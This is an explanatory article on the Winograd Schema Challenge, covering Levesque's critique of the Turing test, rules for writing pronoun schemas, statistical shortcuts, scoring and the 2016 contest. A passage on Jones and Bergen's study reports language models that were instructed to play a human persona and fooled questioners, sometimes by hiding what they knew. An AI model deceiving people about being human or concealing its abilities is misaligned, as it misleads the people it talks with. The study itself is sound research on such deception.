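# The Winograd Schema Challenge: Hector Levesque's Proposed Replacement for the Turing Test

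## What Levesque thought was wrong with the Turing test

The Winograd Schema Challenge is a test of machine intelligence made up of short questions about pronouns. The best-known question uses the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." Asked which object is too big, people answer "the trophy" at once, usually without noticing that "it" could also refer to the suitcase. If "big" is replaced with "small", the answer becomes the suitcase. Grammar doesn't determine the answer in either version, but readers choose correctly because they know that an object has to be smaller than the container it goes into. Researchers call this commonsense knowledge, meaning the knowledge about objects, people and events that nearly every adult has.

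A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in one or two words, where the difference changes what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. It is named after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, who used an example in 1972 in which town councillors refuse a permit to angry demonstrators because "they" feared violence, or because "they" advocated violence. Most readers take the first "they" to be the councillors and the second to be the demonstrators.

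Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed that researchers assemble a set of Winograd schemas and use them to test AI programs, as a challenge along the lines of the Turing test. He described his field on *Winograd Schema Challenge*, an episode of the Data Skeptic podcast, as knowledge representation and reasoning, the branch of AI concerned with putting knowledge into a form from which a program can draw conclusions. He presented the proposal alone at a symposium on commonsense reasoning in the spring of 2011. Ernest Davis of New York University and Leora Morgenstern of the company SAIC then joined him for a second paper with the same title. Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz call it an expanded version of the first on their web page of collected schemas, also titled *The Winograd Schema Challenge*. *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012) argues against the Turing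 test, compares the proposal with other tests of language understanding, explains how to write schemas, and prints several dozen examples from a collection that then held more than 100.

### The trouble with conversation

Alan Turing proposed his test in 1950 because he thought the question "can machines think?" was too vague to be worth debating. In the test's standard form, a questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, each trying to convince the questioner that it is the human. The machine passes if the questioner cannot reliably tell them apart.

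Levesque and his co-authors agreed with Turing that behaviour is the right thing to judge, and that it is arbitrary to also require a certain appearance or a biological body. They also accepted typed English as a rich enough medium, unlike critics such as Stevan Harnad, who wanted a test to cover more than language. They disagreed with Turing about whether free conversation is the right way to elicit the behaviour.

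Levesque and his colleagues objected first to the deception. A machine that truthfully answers "How tall are you?" reveals that it is a machine, so to pass the test it has to invent a height, parents and a life story, or else avoid such questions. They wanted a machine to be able to show that it was thinking without pretending to be a person. Levesque had been moving towards this view for some time. In a footnote to *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), he considered a machine conversing in Chinese, and distinguished fooling the questioner into thinking she is dealing with a Chinese-speaking person from convincing her that the machine understands the Chinese. He wrote that this difference illustrated most clearly what was wrong with the Turing test.

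Levesque also objected that open conversation rewards evasion. ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966, imitated a psychotherapist by very simple means, yet some people believed they were talking to a real one. This worked partly because a therapist of the school it imitated may say very little beyond encouraging the patient to go on, and partly because people are forgiving about what they accept as conversation. Levesque's 2009 paper gives the more extreme example of a speaker who says only "I love the Yankees!" and might pass for a fanatical baseball fan.

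In 2012, Levesque and colleagues found more evidence in the Loebner competition, a contest based on a restricted version of the Turing test. Its transcripts contained puns, quotations, jokes and emotional outbursts, but hardly any direct answers to questions. The judges had five minutes, and Levesque and colleagues thought this was far too little time to get past the canned small talk.

Levesque's last objection to the Turing test was that two people can read the same transcript, even a long one, and reach different verdicts, with no answer key to show who is right.

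### Four requirements and two rival tests

From these complaints the authors drew up a list of what a replacement should offer:

- The subject has to respond to a broad range of English sentences.
- Adults who grew up speaking English can pass without difficulty.
- Nobody needs expert judges to run the test or mark it.
- When people pass it, we would say they were thinking, as we would with Turing's own test.

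Two existing tests already met some of these conditions. One was the captcha, in which a website shows the visitor a distorted image of a number and asks for the digits. People manage this in seconds, the marking is trivial, and programs of the time did badly. But a captcha involves no English sentences, and Levesque and colleagues doubted that reading distorted digits was thinking in the sense Turing cared about. They could imagine a program matching people at the task after learning from an enormous database of such images, without anyone drawing a general conclusion about its intelligence.

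The textual entailment task came much closer. In this test the subject reads one sentence and says whether a second follows from it. For example, if a report says that police recovered "The Scream", Edvard Munch's famous painting, it follows that Munch painted "The Scream". But if Time Warner is the world's largest media and internet company, it doesn't follow that it is the world's largest company. Levesque and his co-authors liked the format because a yes-or-no question leaves no room for banter and researchers can make progress gradually, from simple word comparisons to real knowledge of the world. They described their own proposal as a variant of this task.

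The word "follows" bothered Levesque and his co-authors. Logicians have an exact definition of entailment, but ordinary subjects cannot be expected to know it, so the organisers told them to say yes if a person reading the first sentence would typically infer that the second was most likely true. Suppose the second sentence is that the recovered painting was worth more than $1,000. Almost everyone would judge this true of a famous Munch, yet the report does not entail it, so a subject could answer either way depending on how literally he or she took the instructions. Training subjects beforehand would help, but Levesque and his co-authors preferred a test that did not depend on such a fine point of logic.

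Levesque and colleagues also found that many of the questions had become fairly easy. One item from 2010 gave a news report of at least 35 deaths in three explosions in Egypt, and the subject had to say whether at least 30 people had died, which takes a little arithmetic. They thought it overly generous to credit a program with human intelligence for doing well on such questions. The objection seems fair, although it applies more to the organisers' choice of questions than to the format. A pronoun question avoids the trouble over definitions, because the subject only has to say who or what the pronoun stands for.

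The authors admitted that it is harder to establish whether the challenge meets the fourth requirement. A programmer might find some regularity in word order or vocabulary that reveals the answers. To guard against this, they paired each sentence with a second one that has almost the same wording but a different answer.

### What a pass would mean

Levesque and colleagues considered two versions of their claim. The strong version is that anything that correctly answers a series of Winograd schema questions is, with very high probability, thinking in the full sense we usually reserve for people. They saw that defending this would commit them to a philosophical position Turing had carefully avoided, so they settled for the weaker claim that anything that answers correctly is very probably behaving in a way that we would say shows thinking in people. Like Turing, they left open whether it is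 "really" thinking.

The best-known attack on the strong claim is in the philosopher John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle imagined himself in a room with a large book of instructions. People outside pass in messages in Chinese, a language he does not know. He follows the book to write replies in Chinese, and the people outside find them as good as a native speaker's. He behaves correctly without understanding any of the messages. A common answer is that the man and the book together understand Chinese, even if the man alone does not. Searle replied that he could memorise the book, so that he was the whole system, and he still would not understand Chinese.

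Levesque's 2009 paper answers that last step. He argued that whether the man understands Chinese depends on what is in the book. If it were a thorough Chinese-English manual, a man who memorised it would end up knowing Chinese. Searle's argument requires a book that produces the right replies without teaching the man Chinese, and Levesque set out to show that no such book could exist. Since nobody knows what a complete book for Chinese would contain, he made his argument about arithmetic instead.

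In Levesque's "Summation Room", a person who cannot add receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers and has to return the sums with the help of a book. One possible book records the answer to every list. Someone using it would be looking up sums and not adding, just as Searle says. But this book could not exist, because there are 10^200 possible lists and Levesque put the number of atoms in the universe at about 10^100, so each atom would have to store about 10^100 answers. Another book, the size of a pamphlet, contains a ten-by-ten table of single-digit sums and rules for working through the columns and carrying. In Levesque's view, a person who learns this book has learned to add, even if he has never heard of addition.

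He also considered an intermediate case, a device holding the sums of all pairs of ten-digit numbers. It would have 10^20 entries, about the limit of what engineers could build in 2009. Using the device once, to add two numbers, is still looking something up. But to add twenty numbers with it, the person has to break up the list and combine partial results, and Levesque was willing to call that addition, with unusually large digits. Past a certain size, then, the only way to get the sums right is to add. Levesque argued that conversation in Chinese is vastly more complex than sums, so there is no reason to suppose it is easier to fake.

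The argument rules out the giant lookup table, but it is less effective against Searle's underlying point. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* gives that point as the claim that syntax does not suffice for semantics, or roughly that rules for handling symbols do not supply their meaning. Levesque granted that the man with the pamphlet may not realise the marks on the page are numbers. For addition this hardly matters, because getting sums by the right sort of procedure is most of what we mean by knowing how to add. With a language, the dispute is about whether the speaker grasps the meaning, so a defender of Searle can accept the whole Summation Room argument and still say that the man in the Chinese Room has a skill without understanding.

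The argument is also hard to carry over to pronoun questions. In 2009 Levesque applied it only to conversation that is unrestricted and as long as necessary, and he allowed that people can fake more limited exchanges by uninteresting means. A series of short two-choice questions is a limited exchange. No table could list every sentence that might come up, but there are many possible methods between looking up answers in a table and understanding. The Summation Room does not show that all of them would fail on Winograd schemas, so the weaker claim was safer to adopt.

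### Deception after 2012

Free conversation is a better test than the complaints suggest. Turing's rules allow a questioner to give the machine the sentence about the councillors, ask for the reason behind its answer, and then change the story. Such follow-up questions let the questioner probe wherever the machine seems weak, which a fixed list of questions does not allow. Levesque and colleagues noted that the philosopher Daniel Dennett had already observed that sentences like Winograd's call for the kind of knowledge and reasoning we associate with intelligence, though he did not make a separate test of them. They also conceded that their test demands less than the conversation about sonnets that Turing had imagined.

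In June 2014 the University of Reading announced that a chatbot named Eugene Goostman had convinced a third of the judges in five-minute chats that it was human. Its programmers had presented it as a thirteen-year-old boy from Ukraine, which gave judges an excuse for its odd English and the gaps in its knowledge. Levesque had already complained about this kind of success, and few researchers took it as a sign of intelligence.

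A much stronger result came from language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to predict words. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen first released their study in 2025 and published a fuller version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen 2026), in May 2026. The fuller version reports more than a thousand games played by 284 students and online workers. In each game, a questioner chatted for up to five minutes with a person and an AI system side by side. The researchers told some of the models to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. When the models had those instructions, questioners picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, well above the 50% expected from guessing, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B 56% of the time. Without the instructions, the figures fell to 36% and 38%. Questioners picked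 ELIZA, by then sixty years old, 23% of the time.

GPT-4.5 had the same knowledge of the world in both conditions, but its score doubled when it was given a character to play. That is good evidence for the complaint about deception. Jones says in *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, UC San Diego's account of the work, that "The Turing test is a game about lying for the models." Even the plain instructions told the models to convince the questioner that they were human, however, so the experiment did not compare lying with honesty. Jones and Bergen remark that a model with no instructions would fail for trivial reasons, such as admitting to being an AI.

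The questioners were free to probe, but they made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they explained their verdicts, they most often cited style, such as a typo or a "human" turn of phrase. Some of the most accurate verdicts rested on a witness not knowing something, so a model now does better by hiding what it knows. This seems a more serious deception than Levesque's example of a machine having to invent a height.

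Longer conversations did not help the questioners either. Levesque and colleagues had blamed much of the trouble on the Loebner competition's five-minute limit, although Turing had suggested that length. Jones and Bergen ran a further study with fifteen-minute conversations, and questioners still chose GPT-5, playing the same character, as the human 59% of the time.

Jones and Bergen do not accept that the models passed on tricks alone. Each game set a model against a real person, so to pass, the model had to seem the more human of the two about half the time, and they doubt that surface mannerisms could achieve that. They may be right, and a machine that deceives people this well may also understand a great deal. But they read the test as measuring how humanlike a machine seems, not as a direct test of intelligence, which is close to Levesque's objection. People still disagree about what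 a pass means. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, finds some who think language models have passed and therefore show signs of thinking, some who think they have passed but are not intelligent, and some who deny that they have passed.

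## How to write a Winograd schema and check it

Levesque's test needs no judge to think of good questions and interpret the answers, as a Turing test does, so that work falls to the people who write the questions. Levesque and colleagues gave them four rules. The sentence must name two parties of the same kind: two men, two women, two objects or two groups. It must contain a pronoun, or a possessive such as "his", that refers to one party but would suit the other just as well. The question must be which party that word refers to. Finally, the sentence must contain a special word that the writer can replace with an alternate word so that the answer changes but the sentence still makes sense. Each of the two sentences, used alone as a test question, is called a schema half.

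A writer might start with the sentence "The lawyer asked the witness a question, but he was reluctant to repeat it", in which "he" refers to the lawyer. Replacing "repeat" with "answer" makes "he" refer to the witness. The two words need not be opposites, and the sentence can be about anything, although Levesque and his co-authors hoped to keep the vocabulary simple enough for a child.

The model for the schemas was Winograd's sentence: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." The alternate word for "feared" is "advocated". In an earlier version, from Winograd's 1970 thesis, the councilmen refused the permit to a group of women. Davis mentions this in his annotated list, *A Collection of Winograd Schemas*, and adds that Winograd saw a use for the right answer in translating the sentence into French, where the translator has to know who "they"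 are because the pronoun has a gender.

*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) spells out the knowledge behind each reading. A council that fears violence from a group has a reason to refuse it a permit, but the group's own fear of violence would rarely be a reason. The council also has a reason to refuse if the group advocates violence, but not if the council itself does. Readers probably also rely on stereotypes about how councils and protesters regard violence. Other readings remain possible, and Levesque and colleagues imagined a bizarre town whose councillors advocate violence and refuse the permit to make the point. They required only that such a reading would never trouble an ordinary person, whom they called "your Aunt Edna".

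### What the changed word rules out

A program that always chooses the party nearest to the pronoun picks the demonstrators in both halves of Winograd's sentence, which is wrong with "feared" and right with "advocated". A program that always chooses the subject of the sentence gets the opposite result. Any calculation that uses only the words the two halves share, however elaborate, gives the same answer both times. The correct answers differ, so it is right for exactly one half. If the tester picks one half of each pair at random, such a program's expected score is 50%.

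This argument works without anyone listing the possible cues in advance, but it doesn't cover cues in the changed word itself. If people usually wrote "feared" about councils and "advocated" about demonstrators, a program could get both halves right without considering permits. Levesque and colleagues thought it "wildly implausible" that statistics would flip the answer in this case. They also argued that "given" and "received", which they used in a schema about Joan thanking Susan for her help, appear in much the same contexts. These judgements are about particular words, so the writer has to make them again for every schema.

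The judgement can be difficult even when the changed word is plain. In one of Davis's schemas, Susan knew about an accident involving Ann's son, and the sentence continues either "so she told her about it" or "because she told her about it". Linguists have found that such connecting words affect whom readers expect a pronoun to refer to. After "Sally frightened Mary because she", readers expect "she" to be Sally, and after "Sally frightened Mary, so she", they expect Mary. If similar expectations gave the right answers about Susan and Ann, a program could use them to solve the schema without any knowledge of accidents. Davis kept the schema because he had no reason to think that they gave the right answers.

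### Failed schemas and repairs

Levesque made up three bad schemas to show what to avoid, and Davis later listed them with his own failed schemas on a page called *Failed examples of Winograd Schemas*.

One of Levesque's examples begins "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant", with "carcinogenic" as the alternate word. Only the women can be pregnant and only the pills can be carcinogenic, so a program can work out what "they" refers to without using the rest of the sentence. Linguists call this kind of limit on which nouns a word can sensibly describe a selectional restriction. A program could learn this one from text in which "pregnant" occurs near "women" much more often than near "pills". A word with two meanings sometimes avoids the problem. Davis wrote a schema about people who can't put Paul's books down, in which "they" are either "gripped" or "popular". A book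 can be gripped by a hand, but it can't be fascinated, so "fascinated" would have given the answer away.

Another bad schema is "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast", with "slow" as the alternate word. Both vehicles can go fast, so there is no selectional restriction, but people associate speed much more with racecars than with school buses. Levesque and colleagues replaced the racecar with a delivery truck. They also recommended randomly chosen personal names, since a particular word is no more connected with "Joan" than with "Susan".

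The boundary between a restriction and an association is not sharp. In one of Davis's failed schemas, someone tries to keep dogs out of a kitchen by putting a chair in the doorway, but it is too "wide" (the doorway) or too "small" (the chair). A chair can also be wide, but the word suits doorways well enough that a program could choose the right answer by association alone. Replacing "small" with "narrow" makes the schema worse, because "narrow" also suits doorways and readers struggle to see that it must refer to the chair.

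Levesque's remaining example fails because people cannot agree on the answer. In "Frank was jealous when Bill said that he was the winner of the competition", Bill is clearly the winner. Replacing "jealous" with "pleased" is meant to make Frank the winner, but Frank might be pleased for Bill. In the repaired version, Bill is Frank's longtime rival, and Frank feels "vindicated" if he has won or "crushed" if Bill has. Levesque and colleagues admitted that this vocabulary was perhaps too rich.

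Readers caught a similar fault in a schema that had been in the collection for some time. The speaker takes a flower pot out to the garage, and "it" is full of either dirt or tools. Several people found the "tools" version confusing because a garage full of tools is not much more plausible than a flower pot full of tools.

### Counting patterns on the web

A program can also look for patterns larger than a link between two words. Levesque described one such shortcut in a 2013 lecture, published as *On our best behaviour* (2014). The program reduces the sentence to a relation between the two parties and a property that one of them has, then checks which combination appears more often on the web.

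The shortcut is well suited to one of the published schemas: "The man couldn't lift his son because he was so heavy." The relation is "x couldn't lift y" and the property is "heavy". If web pages describe y as heavy more often than x, the program answers "the son". With the alternate word, "weak", x should have the higher count, and the program answers "the man". Switching to the alternate word doesn't defeat this method, nor does checking that nobody associates sons with heaviness.

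Levesque defeated the program by changing words outside the relation and the property. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is so small," "it" is the suitcase. Replacing "because" with "despite the fact that" makes "it" the trophy. The relation and the property stay the same, so the program gives the same answer to both sentences. In another of his examples, Fred is the only man alive who remembers the speaker's father as an infant. In "When Fred first saw my father, he was twelve years old," "he" is Fred, but changing "years" to "months" makes "he" the father. Statistics about people's ages when they see each other won't help, because the reader has to remember from the previous sentence that the father was a baby at the time.

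These examples defeat a program that ignores most of the sentence. A program that kept "despite the fact that" could count those patterns separately if it had enough text. Trichelair, Emami and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks* that many of the published schemas are two clauses joined by a word like "because", so they lack this protection against the simpler program.

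### Three schemas an hour

In 2012 Levesque and his co-authors did not discuss how they wrote schemas, because the process seemed easy and not very interesting, but they later changed their minds. Davis wrote most of the collection in the summer of 2010, working an hour a day for a month. He produced three schemas an hour, "rarely fewer, almost never more". In 2015 he wrote another 60, somewhat more slowly.

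Kocijan, Davis, Morgenstern and colleagues attribute most of the difficulty to the way English speakers use pronouns, which follows habits that go beyond grammar and that linguists do not fully understand. Suppose a writer says that Barbara has two sons but Ann has no children, and continues, "Her children are in elementary school." Readers take "her" to mean Ann, who was mentioned last, and then try to make sense of the contradiction. Even Winograd's example depends on its sentence structure. When people read "The demonstrators were denied a permit by the city council because they feared violence", they generally take "they" to mean the demonstrators. The writer has to find a structure in which a single word can overcome any preference readers have for one party.

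Many promising sentences therefore never became schemas. Davis tried "Tom's books are full of mistakes", followed by the remark that some of "them" are "foolish" or "worthless", but "foolish mistakes" is too common a phrase. He also found a sentence in an article about the novelist Jim Powell, who had discovered letters from the Victorian novelist George Meredith "to his great-great-grandmother". Here "his" must refer to Powell, since few people can write to their own great-great-grandmother. If "great-great-grandmother" is changed to "friend", "his" refers to Meredith. Davis thought this was a good pair until he realised that he had misread the original sentence himself.

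Non-experts have produced many more pairs than experts, but worse ones. *WinoGrande* (2019) describes a project that paid online workers $0.40 for each pair of sentences. Because writing pairs from scratch was demanding, the workers' wording became repetitive, so the organisers had them build each pair around a word from a randomly assigned how-to article. Kocijan and colleagues say the results are often flawed and do not come close to meeting Levesque's guidelines.

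The experts also missed clues that give away the answer. Researchers have long used the first 273 schema halves of the published collection as a standard test set, called WSC273. Trichelair and colleagues showed three people only the clause containing the pronoun and the two possible answers. In one item, a tree has crashed through a roof, and the speaker has to get "it" repaired. The three saw only "get it repaired", "the tree" and "the roof", which is enough to pick the roof, because people repair roofs and not trees. All three found a strong association of this kind in 37 of the 273 items, or 13.6%. They disagreed on another 42, so a less strict standard would have given a higher figure.

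In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) automated the check. They deleted the two parties from each sentence, leaving fragments such as "doesn't fit into because it is too large", and had a language model choose between the parties anyway. The model got both halves right in 40% of pairs, against 25% for guessing. After they removed the items that Trichelair's annotators had identified, it still got both halves right in 34%. No cue that ignores the changed word can give the right answer for both halves, so the model was probably using the changed word itself or had memorised published sentences. It solved the trophy pair with the parties deleted, and Elazar and colleagues suspect that it had memorised that much-quoted example.

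### Can anyone check that a question is Google-proof?

Levesque and colleagues called a schema Google-proof if having a large body of English text would probably not help much in answering it, provided nobody had already posted the answers on the web.

Davis used Google to check some doubtful cases. One schema is about an uncle who still wins at tennis against his nephew Joe, although "he" is 30 years "older" or "younger". "He" is the uncle if the word is "older" and Joe if it is "younger". In January 2011, Google reported 14.5 million pages for "uncle older" and 9.6 million for "uncle younger". The higher count didn't show that "uncle" was associated with "older", because "older" was nearly four times as common as "younger" on the web. "Uncle" appeared on about 4% of the pages with "older" and 10% of those with "younger", so Davis saw no reason to reject the schema.

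The Google check worked less well for "I'm sure that my map will show this building; it is very famous." A search returned 500 million pages for "famous map" and only 250 million for "famous building", so the item seemed safe. Trichelair and colleagues later used the same sentence as an example of one that people can solve by association. Davis had warned that Google's page counts were notoriously unreliable. Kocijan and colleagues add that Google can give different users different results and that the text it searches is always changing.

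The number of matches depends heavily on which text is searched. In *An Analysis of Dataset Overlap on Winograd-Style Tasks*, Emami, Trischler and colleagues (2020) searched the training text of two language models for sentences resembling the WSC273 items. A match had to contain the item's two main verb phrases in the same order, within ten words of each other. They found matches for 53 of the 273 items in the text of a model trained on books and Wikipedia, and for 252 in the text of a model also trained on news and other web pages. Both searches included the practice questions that researchers had used to prepare the models, so not every match came from ordinary writing.

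At least 26 items appeared word for word, but the researchers found no sign that these copies helped. A copied question does not show what its pronoun refers to. An ordinary sentence about someone who "couldn't lift it because it was so heavy" is more useful, and is the kind of evidence that a program using Levesque's shortcut would count. Test organisers can prevent copying by keeping material secret, but ordinary sentences like that one would still be available. Davis never published his 60 schemas from 2015, and WinoGrande's creators withheld the answers to their test questions, as *WinoWhat* (2025) notes.

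Amsili and Seminck (2017), in *A Google-Proof Collection of French Winograd Schemas*, avoided the problem of changing text by using a fixed collection of 1.6 billion words from French websites. They had adapted 107 English schemas, often with different nouns, because in French both parties must have the same grammatical gender. To measure how strongly two words go together, they used mutual information:

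MI(x, y) = log₂ [ P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y)) ]

P(x) and P(y) are the probabilities of finding each word, and P(x, y) is the probability of finding them together. The score is 0 if the words appear together only as often as chance predicts, and each extra point means they appear together twice as often relative to chance. In one schema, a sculpture falls off a shelf because "it" was too "cluttered". The French word for "sculpture" scores 4.23 with "cluttered", and the word for "shelf" scores 10.01. Relative to chance, "shelf" therefore appears with "cluttered" about 55 times as often as "sculpture" does, so the method correctly chooses the shelf.

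The method had suitable words to compare in only 180 questions, and for 49 of those the collection of text had no usable counts. On the other 131, the method was right 55% of the time. When Amsili and Seminck accepted an answer only if the scores differed by at least 2.5, accuracy rose to 70%, but only 30 questions qualified. They concluded that the schema collection as a whole seemed to be Google-proof. The average makes the collection look somewhat more Google-proof than it is, because 44 of the 107 schemas have personal names as answers, and names give the method almost no useful information.

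They also made no claim about more sophisticated methods. A schema is supposed to resist "obvious" statistics, but they could not say which statistics count as obvious. They were unsure, for example, about word2vec, a method from 2013 that represents each word as a list of numbers learned from the words around it. A result like theirs therefore applies only to one method and one body of text, and somebody has to repeat the test when either improves.

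Wang, Seminck and Amsili (2022), in *Investigating associative, switchable and negatable Winograd items on renewed French data sets*, asked people instead. Participants saw a question and its two answers without the sentence, and could reply that neither seemed more likely. On one distinct group of items, more than 76% of participants still picked the right answer. A language model scored 90% on that group and averaged 59% on samples of the same size from the other items. On three items, most participants chose the wrong answer, and so did the model. In one of these, participants thought a fish was more likely than a worm to look delicious, although in the schema the fish eats the worm. A questionnaire like this doesn't go out of date when the web grows, but it only catches associations that people notice, and Elazar's model still found cues in the English set after three careful readers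 had read through it.

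## How the test is given and scored

In 2012, Levesque and colleagues proposed keeping a library of checked schemas hidden from contestants and giving each program a randomly chosen half of every schema. The program picks one of the two parties as its answer, so a computer can assemble the test and grade it. They thought 50 questions would be enough to rule out guessing and would take a person about 25 minutes. To pass, a program would have to come close to human accuracy, which they presumed would be near 100%.

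On a test of fifty questions, a program that flips a coin for each answer has about one chance in 475 million of getting at least 45 right.

The proposal made allowances for early programs. Well before a test, the organisers would publish a list of all the words in it, about 500 apart from names. The list would include both the special and the alternate words, so contestants could not tell which version of a question they would get. Levesque and his co-authors also imagined separate libraries for different subjects and levels of difficulty. The trophy question would suit anyone aged ten or over, while Winograd's question about the councillors was at university level. They placed another schema between these two, in which a large ball crashes through a table because "it" was made of "steel" or "styrofoam". Adults who know what styrofoam is find the answer obvious, but someone who has heard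 the word only a few times may not.

### A penalty for wrong answers

In his 2013 lecture, Levesque gave a stricter scoring rule:

score = max(0, N − k × wrong) / N

In the scoring formula, N is the number of questions, "wrong" is the number of wrong answers, and k is the penalty for each one. Levesque's example values were N = 25 and k = 5. With these values, one error gives a score of 0.8, two give 0.6, and five or more give 0. A program needs at least 21 right answers to score above zero, and one that guesses has about a 1 in 2,200 chance of getting them.

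The rule stops programs from scoring by guessing, but it measures progress poorly. A program that gets 20 of 25 answers right receives the same zero as one that gets 12, although guessing would normally produce far fewer than 20. In 2012 Levesque and his co-authors had listed gradual progress among the main advantages of their test.

The rule is also hard on people. In 2015 David Bender gave 40 questions each to 403 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. *Human tests of materials for the Winograd Schema Challenge 2016* (Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, 2016) reports that they answered 92.1% correctly. At that rate, a person would make about two errors in 25 questions and score 0.6. Someone with a 92.1% chance of getting each question right would fall short of a pass mark of 0.8 about 60% of the time.

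Children did much worse. In *A Data-Driven Metric of Hardness for WSC Sentences*, Isaak and Michael (2018) tested 126 pupils aged 11 to 15 in Cyprus, giving each 25 of the published questions. The pupils averaged 60.8%, or about ten errors, which scores zero under Levesque's rule. Most were not native English speakers, but the nine who were averaged only 54.8%, so Isaak and Michael suggest that age may matter more than language. But nine is a small group, and the pupils took the test during a school break in return for a chocolate bar, so some may not have tried hard.

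### Choosing questions that people agree on

Bender's participants answered published questions, some of which were flawed. For the first contest, in 2016, the organisers tested unpublished questions on people and kept the ones that worked.

They tested questions from 89 Winograd schemas that they had written themselves. They also tested 108 pronoun disambiguation problems, which are taken from ordinary text and have no paired sentence that reverses the answer. In one of these, from a children's book, a donkey hoped that the wart on its hind leg "would disappear, and it did." Here "it" is the wart, although grammar would also allow the donkey or the leg.

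The organisers edited most of these passages. According to Commonsense Reasoning's *Pronoun Disambiguation Problems*, they shortened the background, simplified the wording, and sometimes changed a character's sex to make a pronoun ambiguous. They also changed the characters' names so that readers would not recognise the books.

Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz recruited 21 fluent English speakers, seven of them native. Most were computer science students at New York University. Nobody saw both halves of a schema, because reading one might affect how a person read the other. Participants worked on paper and could mark a question "X" if they found it truly ambiguous. The organisers offered this option to find badly written questions, though programs in the contest would gain nothing by using it. The organisers acknowledged that participants might have guessed the hope was for no X's.

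Participants gave the intended answer 91% of the time on the pronoun disambiguation problems, and 92% and 93% of the time on the two sets of schema halves. Those who answered all 197 questions in an hour averaged about 18 seconds per question, well under the 30 seconds assumed in the 2012 estimate. On the pronoun disambiguation problems, native speakers averaged 95% and non-native speakers 88%, but three low scores account for about half of that gap. On three of the schema halves, fewer than half of the participants chose the intended answer. Davis and colleagues wrote that it would probably not be reasonable to call the participants' answers to one of these wrong.

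From this material, the organisers chose 60 pronoun disambiguation problems and 60 schemas. All 19 people who took the pronoun disambiguation problems had agreed on the answer to 33 of the 60, and at least 16 had agreed on each of the rest. The organisers checked both halves of each schema, since either could appear in the test. Nine people had answered each half. In 38 schemas, nobody answered either half wrong, and in the other 22, each half had at most one wrong answer.

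In *Planning, Executing, and Evaluating the Winograd Schema Challenge*, the organisers' published plan for the contest, Morgenstern, Davis and Ortiz set a different standard: on at least nine questions in ten, all the human annotators would have given the correct answer. The 19 participants were unanimous on only 55% of the final pronoun disambiguation problems. But the plan allowed as few as three annotators, and three people are much more likely to be unanimous than 19.

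The participants had correctly answered 96.75% of the 60 pronoun disambiguation problems that the organisers kept. This figure overstates human accuracy because the organisers had used the same answers to choose which problems to keep, and Davis and colleagues said it was not a statistically sound measure. They set the threshold for "near human" performance at 90%, which they called conservative. That threshold roughly matches people's accuracy on the whole pool, so it was a little low for programs that would be tested only on the clearest problems.

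### Is the test too small?

The published collection was never large, because good schemas are hard to write. In *On the Evaluation of Common-Sense Reasoning in Natural Language Understanding*, Trichelair, Emami and colleagues (2018) called its small size the main drawback of the challenge. A program that guesses on all 273 questions of WSC273 has a 4% to 5% chance of scoring above 55%. If a researcher tries ten such programs and reports the best, the chance rises to 37%. This mattered in 2018 because the best single models scored around 55%. Trichelair and colleagues also complained that researchers had no separate questions for adjusting their programs before the test.

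Kocijan and colleagues, who include Davis and Morgenstern, replied that the test was not meant to detect such small differences. A sample of 100 would be small for an election poll, where the result may depend on two or three percentage points. But people score around 95% on Winograd schemas, and the programs of 2011 scored little better than 50%. A program that was really 95% accurate would score as low as 50 out of 100 only about once in 10^36 tests. They also saw no point in training programs specifically on Winograd schemas. They thought a program should learn to interpret pronouns in general and then take the test.

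The reply is sound for judging whether a program has reached human level. It doesn't help a researcher who wants to know whether a score of 55% is a real improvement on 50%, the question Trichelair and colleagues had raised. Kocijan and colleagues also conceded that about 100 schemas can measure accuracy on pronouns well enough but are unlikely to touch all the areas of commonsense knowledge an intelligent person has.

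### The contest of July 2016

In July 2014 the speech-technology company Nuance Communications agreed to sponsor a contest with a $25,000 prize. Charles Ortiz, one of the organisers, ran an AI laboratory at Nuance. The organisers planned two rounds, the first with pronoun disambiguation problems and the second with schema halves. A program needed at least 90% in the first round to enter the second. To win the prize, it had to score at least 90% in both and come within five percentage points of human performance, according to Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz in *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16*. An earlier plan allowed a gap of only three points.

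The organisers used pronoun disambiguation problems in the first round mainly to save schemas for programs with a real chance of winning. Levesque had conceived the challenge as a single event, but with a sponsor it might take place every year, and the organisers could not write enough new schemas for that. Morgenstern and colleagues added that useful software has to resolve pronouns in ordinary text, and that passages from many authors might draw on kinds of knowledge that a few schema writers would not think of.

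Using unpaired passages removed the protection that a paired sentence gives. In ordinary text, for example, a pronoun refers more often to the subject of the preceding sentence than to its object, and a program can exploit this pattern without understanding anything. The organisers tried to choose passages in which such patterns would not help, but they could not guarantee this without a second sentence.

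A year earlier, in *What can go wrong with the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Davis (2015) had proposed a single test with roughly equal numbers of the two kinds of question and a pass mark of about 85%. A program with a trick that works perfectly on schema halves but is useless on ordinary text would get all of the schema halves and about half of the other questions right, or about 75% overall. A program that relied on the habits of ordinary text would also get no more than that. The two-round contest required a winner to do well on both kinds, so it offered similar protection, but only if someone reached the second round.

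Contestants had to bring their programs on a laptop. The organisers planned to allow internet access only by cable and only to a few sites, and to record all traffic. Google's search engine was one of the permitted sites, so the questions had to be Google-proof in practice. If a program that used the internet was eligible for a prize, the organisers would keep the laptop and run the test again at an undisclosed time within two weeks. They would disqualify a winner who did not submit a paper explaining how the program worked.

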